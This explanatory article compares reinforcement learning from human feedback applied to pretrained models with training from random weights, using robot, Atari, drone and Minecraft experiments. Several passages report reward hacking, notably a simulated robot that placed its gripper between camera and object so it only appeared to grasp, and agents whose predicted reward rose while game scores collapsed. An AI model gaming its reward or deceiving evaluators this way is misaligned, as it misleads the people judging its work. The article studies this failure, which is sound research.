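# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as fine-tuning or from scratch: when each is preferable

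## What "fine-tuning" and "from scratch" mean here

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In its most common form, a person compares two examples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. Training on many such choices shifts the system towards behaviour that people prefer. The method suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge. In 2017 researchers used it to train deep neural networks on simulated robots and video games. From 2019 they applied it to language models, and OpenAI named RLHF as the training method for ChatGPT when it announced the model in 2022.

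In the 2017 experiments, the networks began with random weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The later language models had already learned from a vast amount of text before anyone compared two of their answers, and developers now treat feedback as a late stage of training for a model that can already write. Whether feedback works best at that stage, and on which tasks, is an empirical question. The usual terms blur distinctions that the answer depends on, so they need to be defined first.

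### A robot that clears a table

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) opens with the problem of training a robot to clean a table. The robot needs a policy, a rule that takes in camera and joint-sensor readings and outputs the next movement. The policy is usually a neural network. Before training, the network's weights are random, so the arm moves aimlessly. Reinforcement learning improves the policy through trial and error. The robot acts and receives a number called the reward at each step, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

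Someone has to supply the reward, and it is hard to write a good formula for a cleared table. Giving one point for every object that leaves the table would also reward sweeping the dishes onto the floor. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for behaviour that raises the measured reward in a way its designers did not intend.

One way round the problem is to show the robot what to do. A person guides the arm through the job while a computer records the sensor readings and movements. This recording is called a demonstration. Behavioural cloning then uses ordinary supervised learning to train the policy to make the movement that the person made in each recorded situation. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that the demonstrator must already know how to do the task, and that a policy trained only to imitate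 cannot do much better than the person it imitates. Comparing clips takes less skill, because someone who cannot steer the arm can still watch two clips and say in which one the robot does the job better.

Pretraining is the first, large-scale stage of training, before any training on the particular task. In this stage, a robot might learn from recordings of many other tasks, and a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text.

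The starting policy is the policy when preference learning begins. A policy learns from scratch if its weights are random at that point, so it has not been pretrained or trained on demonstrations. Preference fine-tuning means further training an already trained policy to fit preference comparisons, with reinforcement learning or another algorithm.

### From comparisons to a reward

People are too slow to judge every movement, since reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked for judgements on less than 1% of the behaviour and trained a second network, the reward model, to supply scores for the rest. In their set-up a person sees two segments of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and then picks one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model scores every step, and the scores add up to a total for each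 segment. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two totals into the probability that a person will prefer segment A to segment B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives a total of 2.0 to a clip in which the arm lifts a cup into a tub, and 1.0 to a clip in which it only nudges the cup. Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^1.0 about 2.72, the predicted chance that a person prefers the lift is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Totals of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and comparisons can show that lifting is better than nudging but not whether either is good.

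Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks the lift and 1.31 if they pick the nudge, and the larger loss moves the weights further. People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, with either option equally likely. This lowers the predicted probability of the lift from 73% to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the reward model's scores, and people compare samples of the policy's new behaviour.

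Many of the "preferences" in this literature come from a program, which might compare two clips of a video game by checking which one earned more points. Such synthetic labels cost little and agree perfectly with the score, whereas human judges differ among themselves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Other studies use an AI judge, or a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as whether an answer is correct. Results from any of these substitutes may not hold for human preferences.

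### The usual order for language models

When the policy is a language model, its action is an answer to a prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a policy starts from random weights and often receives rewards step by step. A language model starts from pretrained weights and usually receives a single score for the whole answer.

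Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for RLHF as fine-tuning with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They began with GPT-3, which had been pretrained to continue text but did not reliably follow instructions. They first trained it further on answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, is behavioural cloning with text as the demonstrations. To train the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts adjusted the fine-tuned model to earn high scores from the reward model. A KL penalty limited how far the model moved from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting policy. The penalty grows as the two policies' output probabilities diverge.

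*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still describes training a reward model first and then applying reinforcement learning to a supervised fine-tuned model. Practice has become more elaborate. Lambert describes recipes with many rounds of training, recipes that add reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and recent ones that train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one. He writes that supervised fine-tuning is still used in every modern model trained with RLHF.

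Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) explains that this replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. In language-model practice, this is also preference fine-tuning, because the policy can already generate text.

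### Three questions inside "from scratch"

The label RLHF thus covers very different experiments. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) credits the framework to Christiano and colleagues and says its standard formulation starts from a pretrained policy. That is accurate for current practice with language models, but Christiano and colleagues trained their policies from random weights.

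"From scratch" is no tidier, since it can answer any of three questions:

- Does the policy start with random weights?
- Does the reward model start with random weights?
- Does feedback enter during pretraining, or only afterwards?

Four experiments show how the answers combine. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots using only comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues trained a game-playing agent to imitate a human player before anyone compared its play. InstructGPT went through the sequence above. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored a language model's pretraining text for acceptability, so feedback shaped the model while it was learning to write.

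| Experiment | Policy at the start | Reward model at the start | When feedback enters | Source of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot (Christiano and colleagues) | Random weights | Untrained | From the outset; no pretraining | People; synthetic labels in parallel runs |
| Game agent (Ibarz and colleagues) | Behavioural cloning from a human player | No training before the first comparisons | After behavioural cloning | Mostly synthetic labels; people in some runs |
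| Chat model (Ouyang and colleagues) | Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuned model without its last layer | After pretraining | People |
| Scored pretraining text (Korbak and colleagues) | Random weights | Ready-made scoring tools | During pretraining | Automatic scores for toxicity, personal data and code style |

The simulated robots come closest to learning from comparisons alone. Episodes normally end when the robot falls over, which signals that falling is bad, so Christiano and colleagues removed this hint. In their video-game runs, by contrast, they trained the reward model on the first comparisons for a while before it began to guide the policy, to lower the risk that the policy would irreversibly learn something bad from an untrained reward model. Starting with a random reward model is therefore a separate risk from starting with a random policy.

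Ibarz and colleagues use "pretraining" for a stage in which the agent copied recordings of the same game it then had to play. This gave it a start on one task, without the breadth that the word implies for a language model. Korbak and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues both started their policies from random weights, but the two experiments have little else in common. Christiano's robot had only people's choices to learn from, whereas Korbak's language model had billions of words of text to imitate and was trained without anyone comparing pairs of its outputs.

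If a chat model needs fewer comparisons than a robot trained from scratch, the reason may be that its policy already writes well, or that its reward model already represents language and only has to learn which answers people like. Comparing InstructGPT with a simulated robot can't separate these explanations, because the two systems differ in both respects and in their task. Ibarz and colleagues came closer to a clean test by training game agents with and without demonstrations, and training the reward model on comparisons in both conditions.

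### The argument for fine-tuning

Lambert holds that effective RLHF requires a strong starting point. Set out in full, the argument for teaching preferences to an already trained policy has four premises:

1. A starting policy reaches behaviour worth comparing.
2. A starting policy saves human labels.
3. Staying near the starting policy preserves its abilities and limits reward hacking.
4. Later training can correct the starting policy's faults.

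If a robot arm only twitches, a person comparing clips has little to choose between. Ibarz and colleagues make the same point about games, where random exploration reaches too few situations, so the clips look alike and the person's answers carry little information. A good starting policy provides coverage, which is the amount of probability it gives to good behaviour. Not every task requires coverage at the start, because the simulated robots learned from random starting policies, so the case for a good starting policy has to depend on which tasks are hard to explore.

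The saving in labels arises because each comparison conveys little information. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds on average per comparison, or 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour, and a choice between two clips carries at most one bit. Ibarz and colleagues estimated the actual yield at a few hundred bits per hour. A demonstration records a long run of sensible actions in the time it takes to perform them, but that time should be counted as human labour too. Pretraining on text that people wrote for other purposes avoids this new labour.

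A reward model is an imperfect substitute for a person, and a policy that strays far enough from its starting point is likely to find behaviour that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues added their KL penalty for this reason. But limiting reward hacking does not always preserve a model's abilities. Even with the penalty, their models scored worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and they had to mix in pretraining updates to recover most of the loss. Staying close to the starting model also preserves abilities only if that model has some, which a model with random weights does not.

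The other benefits depend on being able to correct faults later, because a policy that starts with useful skills also starts with bad habits. Korbak and colleagues doubt that preference fine-tuning removes these habits well, since large language models resist forgetting their training data. In their experiments, feedback during pretraining worked as well as later correction or better. If what Lambert calls the elicitation view is right, training after pretraining would also fail to supply missing abilities, because it mostly draws out what the model can already do. He expects that view to hold only for lighter training, since developers of frontier models now use far more computation for reinforcement learning than they did when the idea took hold.

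## Learning from comparisons with no starting policy

The case for starting from scratch is strongest where nobody can supply a starting policy. Hopper is a simulated robot with a single jointed leg that moves by jumping. No person has a body like that, so a person would struggle to demonstrate a backflip for it. But a person can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip. Christiano and colleagues used 900 such judgements to train Hopper, starting from random weights, to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. The judgements took less than an hour to give.

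The policy also had no demonstrator whose faults it could pick up. If an hour of comparisons can teach a skill that nobody has demonstrated, a starting policy is not always necessary, and what remains is to work out which other tasks are like the backflip.

### Acting, comparing and refitting in parallel

Christiano's team ran three training processes at once. The policy practised in a simulator to raise its score from the current reward model, people compared clips of its behaviour, and supervised learning refitted the reward model to all their choices so far. No process waited for the others, so the policy kept practising while people chose between clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, reports that the backflip took about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that ran much faster than real time.

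At first, people have only a random policy's movements to compare. In the robotics experiments, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. The rate of new comparisons then fell, halving by the two-millionth step. Early comparisons gave the reward model a reasonable start, and later ones corrected it as the behaviour changed. To choose which clips to compare, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons already collected and picked the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

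Spreading the questions over the whole of training mattered. When the experimenters collected every comparison at the beginning instead, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the policy keeps reaching situations on which nobody has given feedback, and the reward model may overrate them. A policy that starts from random weights changes a great deal during training, so its behaviour soon differs from what people first judged.

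### Human labels against the true reward

The eight robotics tasks included running, balancing a pendulum and reaching for a target. Each has a known reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the policy during training and used afterwards to measure success. Contractors labelled six of the tasks, and one of the authors labelled the other two. With 700 labels per task, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded movements that usually lead to success.

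Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels were clearly better. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped more than a similar bonus in the hand-written reward. The instructions for Hopper were just as specific. Contractors were to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. On these tasks, people were therefore applying a short written rule rather than their own taste. The human results also come from only one run per task, while the results for the other conditions are averages over five runs.

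Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels per game. On BeamRider and Pong, training with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to training on the game's own score. The agent approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout. On most games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. They did much worse on Qbert, where the agent failed to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike and colleagues write that the method failed altogether on Qbert and Breakout, though the original paper reports a score of 20 on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

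On the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true reward. The score goes up when the car overtakes another, which random driving rarely achieves. The labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the policy could learn before it had passed any cars.

The paper's introduction says that people spent 15 minutes to five hours giving feedback, but the paper's description of the contractors' work starts the range at 30 minutes. The abstract of the published version gives the share of behaviour that people judged as about 0.1%, while an earlier version gave it as under 1%.

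Matching a known reward is mostly a check on the method, since anyone who has the reward could train on it directly. The backflip is closer to the intended use. Christiano and colleagues also taught a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, with 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro to keep level with other cars, with about 1,300. They thought it unclear how anyone would write a reward for such behaviour. OpenAI did write one for the backflip, which rewarded backward rotation and gave a bonus for height. It took two hours and worked, but the flip was less elegant. For this task, learning from comparisons therefore saved about an hour of work and produced a better-looking result, as judged by the people who gave the labels.

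### Exploring before anyone gives feedback

The weak point of this procedure is its opening, when a person must choose between two clips of aimless twitching. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, mention demonstrations as a remedy but regard them as too hard to obtain. Their method, PEBBLE, gives the robot a period of exploration first, with no task and no feedback. During this period the reward for each state is

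$$r(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the robot's current state, such as its position and speed, and $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states it has already visited. Before rescaling, a state at distance 0.1 from that neighbour gives a reward of log 0.1, or about −2.3, while a state at distance 2 gives about 0.7. The robot therefore gets more reward for reaching unfamiliar states, and after 10,000 steps its behaviour is varied enough to make comparisons more informative.

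PEBBLE also makes better use of old experience. Christiano's team chose algorithms that learn from recent behaviour because these work better when the reward model changes, but they need far more practice. PEBBLE stores everything the robot has done and keeps learning from it, so the stored scores can become outdated. If an early reward model gives 0.8 to a lunge that ends in a fall, and later comparisons lower the score to −0.5, a policy that learned from the stored 0.8 would keep practising the lunge. PEBBLE therefore relabels all its stored experience with new scores whenever the reward model changes.

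Lee and colleagues ran their main tests with synthetic labels from a scripted teacher. On three locomotion tasks, they allowed 400 to 1,400 labels. With 1,400, PEBBLE performed as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of Christiano's method did worse than its own underlying algorithm trained on the true reward, even with more labels. Six robot-arm tasks needed far more labels, from 2,500 up to the 50,000 used for sweeping an object into a hole or opening a drawer. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano's contractors took, 50,000 labels would take 42 to 69 hours of work, so using this many is practical only because a program supplied the answers.

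An ablation on a four-legged walking task, using 1,400 labels, removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Relabelling produced a large improvement, and adding exploration made learning faster and the final result better. Choosing pairs on which the reward model was uncertain also helped on this task, but made no difference on two simpler ones. Lee and colleagues also added exploration to Christiano's method. This helped the four-legged robot and a two-legged walker, but they report no such gain for the third robot, Cheetah.

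Using their own judgements instead of the script, the authors taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Fifty is far fewer than the earlier 900, but nobody measured the two backflips on a common scale. Another 200 comparisons corrected a case of reward hacking, in which a walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward had earned top scores while using only one leg. Human feedback produced a walk that used both legs.

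### Whether exploration counts as a starting policy

By the strict definition, PEBBLE does not start from scratch, because its policy has already trained for 10,000 steps when the first comparison arrives. Lee and colleagues call this stage "unsupervised pre-training", but it uses no human data and teaches the policy nothing about the task. PEBBLE supports the premise that a policy should produce behaviour worth comparing before people spend time on it. It also gives reason to doubt that the behaviour must come from demonstrations or text, since on tasks like these a robot can generate enough variety on its own.

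Some later work reintroduces human knowledge through the reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) builds on PEBBLE and adds a prior reward to the one learned from comparisons. One version of that prior comes from a model trained on 50 demonstrations. In that version, the demonstrations influence the reward even if the policy was never trained to imitate them.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from scratch in the strict sense, with no recorded experience and no pretrained models. The system learns how the environment responds to actions at the same time as it learns the reward. Before each movement, it simulates many action sequences in its learned model and chooses one that combines high predicted reward with high uncertainty about the outcome. The uncertainty bonus serves the same purpose as PEBBLE's exploration stage, but continues for as long as the comparisons do.

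They tested it on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark, using labels from the true reward. Success averaged 76% over the course of training, compared with 61% to 63% for three alternatives. It was 98% for closing a door, but only 30% for hammering a nail and 36% for the sweeping task. These averages include the early part of training, so final success rates may be higher. The choice of questions could decide whether the method worked, since average success at opening a door fell to 0.1% when the system picked the pairs whose answers it was least able to predict.

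### Label budgets in 2025 and 2026

Most recent studies still build on PEBBLE or compare against it, and most still use synthetic labels. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) select pairs in which the robot arm clearly moves, and in different directions, because they expect people to find these easier to judge. They also reward the arm for visiting states that resemble preferred behaviour but that it has rarely reached. Across six tasks, their best version succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 53% for PEBBLE. However, a script labelled the pairs in these runs, and difficulty does not affect a script's labels, so the results cannot show how much the easier pairs would help a person.

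At the low end, *PB²* (2025) uses 4 to 20 comparisons for simple navigation tasks. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows 100 for a walking robot and 1,000 for opening a door. At the high end, *PRIMT* (2025), which takes its feedback from large pretrained models, allows up to 20,000.

The clearest recent result with human labels comes from *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small quadrotor in simulation to fly repeated vertical loops. Training used no demonstrations and began with PEBBLE's form of exploration. One co-author, who had written the reward function for the same manoeuvre, viewed 1,064 pairs of clips and gave 1,000 usable answers. Labelling and training together took 4 hours 43 minutes. The policy then flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training, and the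 same method later taught it a vertical figure of eight from human preferences alone.

| Work | Task | Comparisons | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robots | 700 per task | Contractors; an author on two tasks |
| Christiano and colleagues | Hopper backflip | 900 | Authors |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated locomotion | 400 to 1,400 | Scripted teacher |
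| Lee and colleagues | Simulated robot arm | 2,500 to 50,000 | Scripted teacher |
| Lee and colleagues | Hopper backflip | 50 | Authors |
| *PB²* | Simple navigation | 4 to 20 | Simulated, with random answers on near-ties |
| *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* | Walking; opening a door | 100; 1,000 | Human labels, by the paper's description |
| Merk and colleagues | Drone loops | 1,000 | One author |

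The drone study also suggests that a budget of synthetic labels should not be treated as equivalent to the same number of human labels. Excluding ties, the annotator agreed with their own reward function on only 60.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Merk and colleagues attribute this to qualities such as smoothness and timing, which a viewer notices but the formula omits. Some of the disagreement could equally be noise, since the study used one annotator and 1.25-second clips. With synthetic labels, the method reached 88.4% of the score achieved with the hand-written reward, but this is weak evidence of how well it would serve a person whose preferences differ so much from the formula.

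The number of comparisons is also becoming a less reliable measure of human effort. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) let people sort clips into two groups and judge one group against the other, so that a single decision yields several preferences. In an evaluation, expert users produced 86.7% more preferences this way than by judging pairs one at a time. Collecting 1,000 preferences from groups may therefore take much less human work than collecting 1,000 from separate choices.

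### Conditions behind the successes

On the tasks where comparisons worked, undirected behaviour already varied in quality. The reward functions for Christiano's robots depend on distances, positions and speeds, so one clip of random movement will usually be slightly better than another. Atari scores change less often, and many synthetic comparisons were ties because neither clip had earned a point. Human labels worked on Enduro because people could see progress that the score didn't reflect. They can do this only if some clip contains progress, which is why comparisons alone fail on certain other games. The drone task barely met this condition. Its policies often got no further than an initial half-flip, and results varied widely between runs even with the hand-written reward.

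The successes also relied on cheap simulation. Each Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, which took about a day on a rented machine. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this cost about $25, compared with $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. The drone policy needed 30 million steps. Simulated training was cheap enough that there was little reason to pay for demonstrations just to shorten it.

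Failure in a simulator is also harmless. Hopper could fall over repeatedly without damage, and PEBBLE's exploration stage rewards a robot for reaching new positions. Nabail and colleagues motivate their method partly by settings where interaction is costly or risky, but they tested it only in simulation. A planner that seeks out uncertain outcomes would need some safeguard before it controlled a machine that can break. Merk's team avoided this problem by training the drone in simulation and flying only finished policies.

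These conditions explain why training from scratch was possible, but it is mainly worthwhile when people can recognise success but cannot demonstrate it. Many of the benchmark tasks don't fit that description. A person could guide a robot arm to open a door, and a formula for rewarding walking already exists, since it was used to generate the synthetic labels. The backflip, the waving leg and the drone's figure of eight are better examples of tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate.

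Even then, people have to be able to see what they are judging. The drone's annotator could follow its path but not its energy use or exact rates of rotation. In another experiment, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, which fixed the problem.

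## Exploration: why a starting policy makes comparisons useful

The simulated robots could learn from comparisons because even their random movements differed in quality. If a task requires a long series of correct moves to produce any result, nearly all random attempts fail in the same way. On such tasks, a starting policy may be the only practical source of behaviour worth comparing.

### Ten correct choices in a row

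Suppose a game offers 18 actions, the full set in the standard Atari test environment, and an attempt succeeds only if the player picks the right action ten times in a row. Random play succeeds with probability (1/18)^10, or about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. A policy that has learned from demonstrations and picks the right action 70% of the time at each step succeeds with probability 0.7^10, which is about 0.028, or once in 35 attempts. The trained policy therefore finds the successful sequence about 100 billion times as often as random play.

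A comparison is informative here if exactly one of the two attempts succeeds. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$P(\text{exactly one success}) = 2p(1-p)$$

For the trained policy, this comes to 2 × 0.028 × 0.972, or about one pair in 18. A person who judges 750 pairs an hour would see such a pair about every minute and a half. For random play, it is one pair in 1.8 trillion, and the same person would have to judge nonstop for about 270,000 years to see one.

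Nearly all the other pairs show two failures. If the judge calls them equal, the reward model is trained to give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 50% whenever two clips have the same total reward, so a reward model that scores all behaviour identically fits every tie perfectly. Ibarz and colleagues note that the loss on a tie cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69, which a reward model with no information about the task already achieves. These ties can correct a reward model that has wrongly scored one failure above another, but they contain no example of success.

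All this assumes that the judge sees only success or failure. If the judge could see how far each attempt got, comparing random attempts would be useful from the start, because in about one pair in ten, exactly one attempt would get the first choice right. The policy could learn the first step from those comparisons, and its new attempts would then differ at the second. A starting policy therefore matters most where the judge cannot see partial progress, or where no attempt makes any.

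### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues tested the value of demonstrations on nine Atari games. Six came from earlier studies. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents rarely do well in these without demonstrations, so a third of the sample favoured demonstrations from the outset. They compared four setups:

- Imitation alone. The agent copied recordings of an expert game tester and received no comparisons.
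- Comparisons alone. The agent started with random weights and learned as Christiano's agents had, but with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.
- Demonstrations and comparisons. The agent copied the tester first, then learned from comparisons of its own play.
- Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels. In addition, a program paired the agent's early clips with clips of the tester and marked the tester's as better.

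The largest budget was 6,800 labels. Of these, 500 covered the agent's initial behaviour, and the rest were collected at a decreasing rate over 50 million steps. Smaller budgets were 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. Most labels were synthetic, and the agent itself could not see the game score. Contractors gave labels only in some of the runs that combined demonstrations with comparisons.

Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which award points so rarely that many of the pairs were ties. In Hero, extra labels helped only when the agent also had demonstrations. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels played better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

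The scores below are from the largest label budget, and those in the last three columns are approximate.

| Game | Tester's average | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from extra labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
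| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |

Demonstrations helped the agent make progress on the hardest games but not master them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored less than a tenth of what the tester did, and even training on the true score raised its score only to 4,640. Demonstrations made little difference on the easier games.

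The gains also cannot all come from a better start. The algorithm kept the tester's recordings in memory throughout training, and an extra term in its loss pushed the agent to value the tester's actions above the alternatives. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed this term, scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so in these games the agent needed continuing guidance as well as a starting policy.

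Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They counted 750 labels an hour and added the time the tester spent playing. At that rate, 6,800 labels take about nine hours. The longest set of demonstrations, for Qbert, took about 84 minutes to record, and 1,133 labels take another 90 minutes, so about three hours of playing and labeling achieved more than nine hours of labeling alone. The estimate leaves out the years of practice behind an expert's play, and the labeling hours are hypothetical because a program gave most of the labels.

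### Harm from demonstrations and from comparisons

The racing game Enduro gave the opposite result. The tester drove poorly, averaging 641 points, and every trained agent did better. Agents without demonstrations improved as they received more labels, but agents with demonstrations did not, because imitating the tester worked against the feedback. Here, gradually removing the imitation term raised the score.

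The Enduro results also suggest that exploration depends on more than the starting policy. Christiano's agent started from random weights and scored 0 with 3,300 synthetic labels. The agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on comparisons alone also started from random weights, but it scored about 1,400 with 3,400 labels. The main change was the reinforcement learning algorithm. The same change lowered scores in BeamRider, so neither algorithm was better in every game.

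In Breakout, the harm came through the reward model. The best strategy is to knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it, but the tester never did this. The automatic labels still marked the tester's play as better than the agent's, which lowered performance. Demonstrations can therefore mislead a system both as actions to copy and as examples of what to reward.

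In Private Eye, an agent that only imitated the tester played well, and adding comparisons made it play much worse. This was probably because too few pairs were informative, so reinforcement learning pulled the agent away from good play towards the scores of a reward model that had seen mostly ties. Automatic labels fixed the problem because each one contrasted the tester's play with something worse. Good coverage at the start is therefore not enough, and the comparisons must also contain enough contrast to improve on what the policy can already do.

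The human contractors tried to supply that contrast, and tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge the contractors marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. They also made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs, which mattered little in most games but did harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Human labels clearly beat synthetic ones only in BeamRider.

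These results make it seem less likely that people's judgments of partial progress can replace a starting policy. Christiano's labellers had helped in Enduro, but there the useful direction was obvious. In a maze of rooms, a person may reward movement towards a door without conveying what the agent should do on reaching it, whereas a demonstration shows the whole route.

### What happens when a new policy inherits the reward model

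If comparisons are hard to obtain at the start of training, one might collect them once, alongside a skilled policy, and reuse the finished reward model. Ibarz and colleagues tried this. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run with the full label budget and trained a new agent on its scores. They describe the new agent as trained "from scratch" but don't make clear whether it still had the demonstrations.

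Training new agents on a finished reward model did not lead to significantly better play than the original procedure in any game, even though scores that no longer change should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it led to much worse play. The new agents engaged in reward hacking, with their predicted reward rising sharply while their game scores collapsed. One weakness was that the reward models tracked the true score well over long stretches of play but less precisely over short ones, so an agent could exploit rewards that arrived at slightly the wrong moment.

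In the original procedure, such behaviour soon appeared in the clips being compared, and the annotator could mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues observed temporary drops of this kind during normal training, but persistent reward hacking only with a frozen reward model. It seems the reward model was reliable mainly for behaviour close to that of the policy it was trained with, and a new policy makes different mistakes as it learns.

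McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, reproduced the problem outside Atari, in small grid-like problems and simulated control tasks. Reward models that had worked for their original policies could fail to train new ones from scratch. How badly they failed depended on the reward model's design and the behaviour in its training data. McKinney and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely test reward models by training new policies with them, because good performance from the original policy can hide the fault.

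The failure is not inevitable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a flawed reward function and uses feedback to correct it. New policies trained on the corrected functions performed nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose management and a pandemic. But in the glucose simulation, performance got worse when training ran for much longer than it had during the repair. So a reward model that works for a new policy may still fail if training continues for longer.

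The usefulness of the labels therefore depends partly on the policy that produced the clips. Even thousands of comparisons between clips from a skilled policy may not help train a new one from scratch.

### Minecraft with and without imitation

The starkest contrast between the two starting points comes from an experiment that didn't use human preferences. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The agents used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, at 20 actions a second. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the player starts directly in front of a tree. Baker and colleagues put a naive random policy's chance of doing this at one in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion.

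Online video could supply a starting policy, but it does not record which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors to play for 1,962 hours while software logged their actions. They used these logs to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. They then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of web video, and trained a policy to imitate the players by behavioural cloning.

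The agent had to craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. Proficient people usually need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The agent earned points for items on a hand-written list of 15, including an eighth of a point for each of the first eight logs, one point for a wooden pickaxe and eight for a diamond pickaxe. It could therefore earn some reward long before it made a diamond pickaxe. The agent trained from scratch started with random policy weights and had the same list of rewards.

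| Starting policy | Outcome of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
| Imitation of general Minecraft video | Reward near 13; learned to mine iron ore and craft furnaces, but not to smelt iron |
| The same, with further imitation of early-game video | Reward of 25; crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
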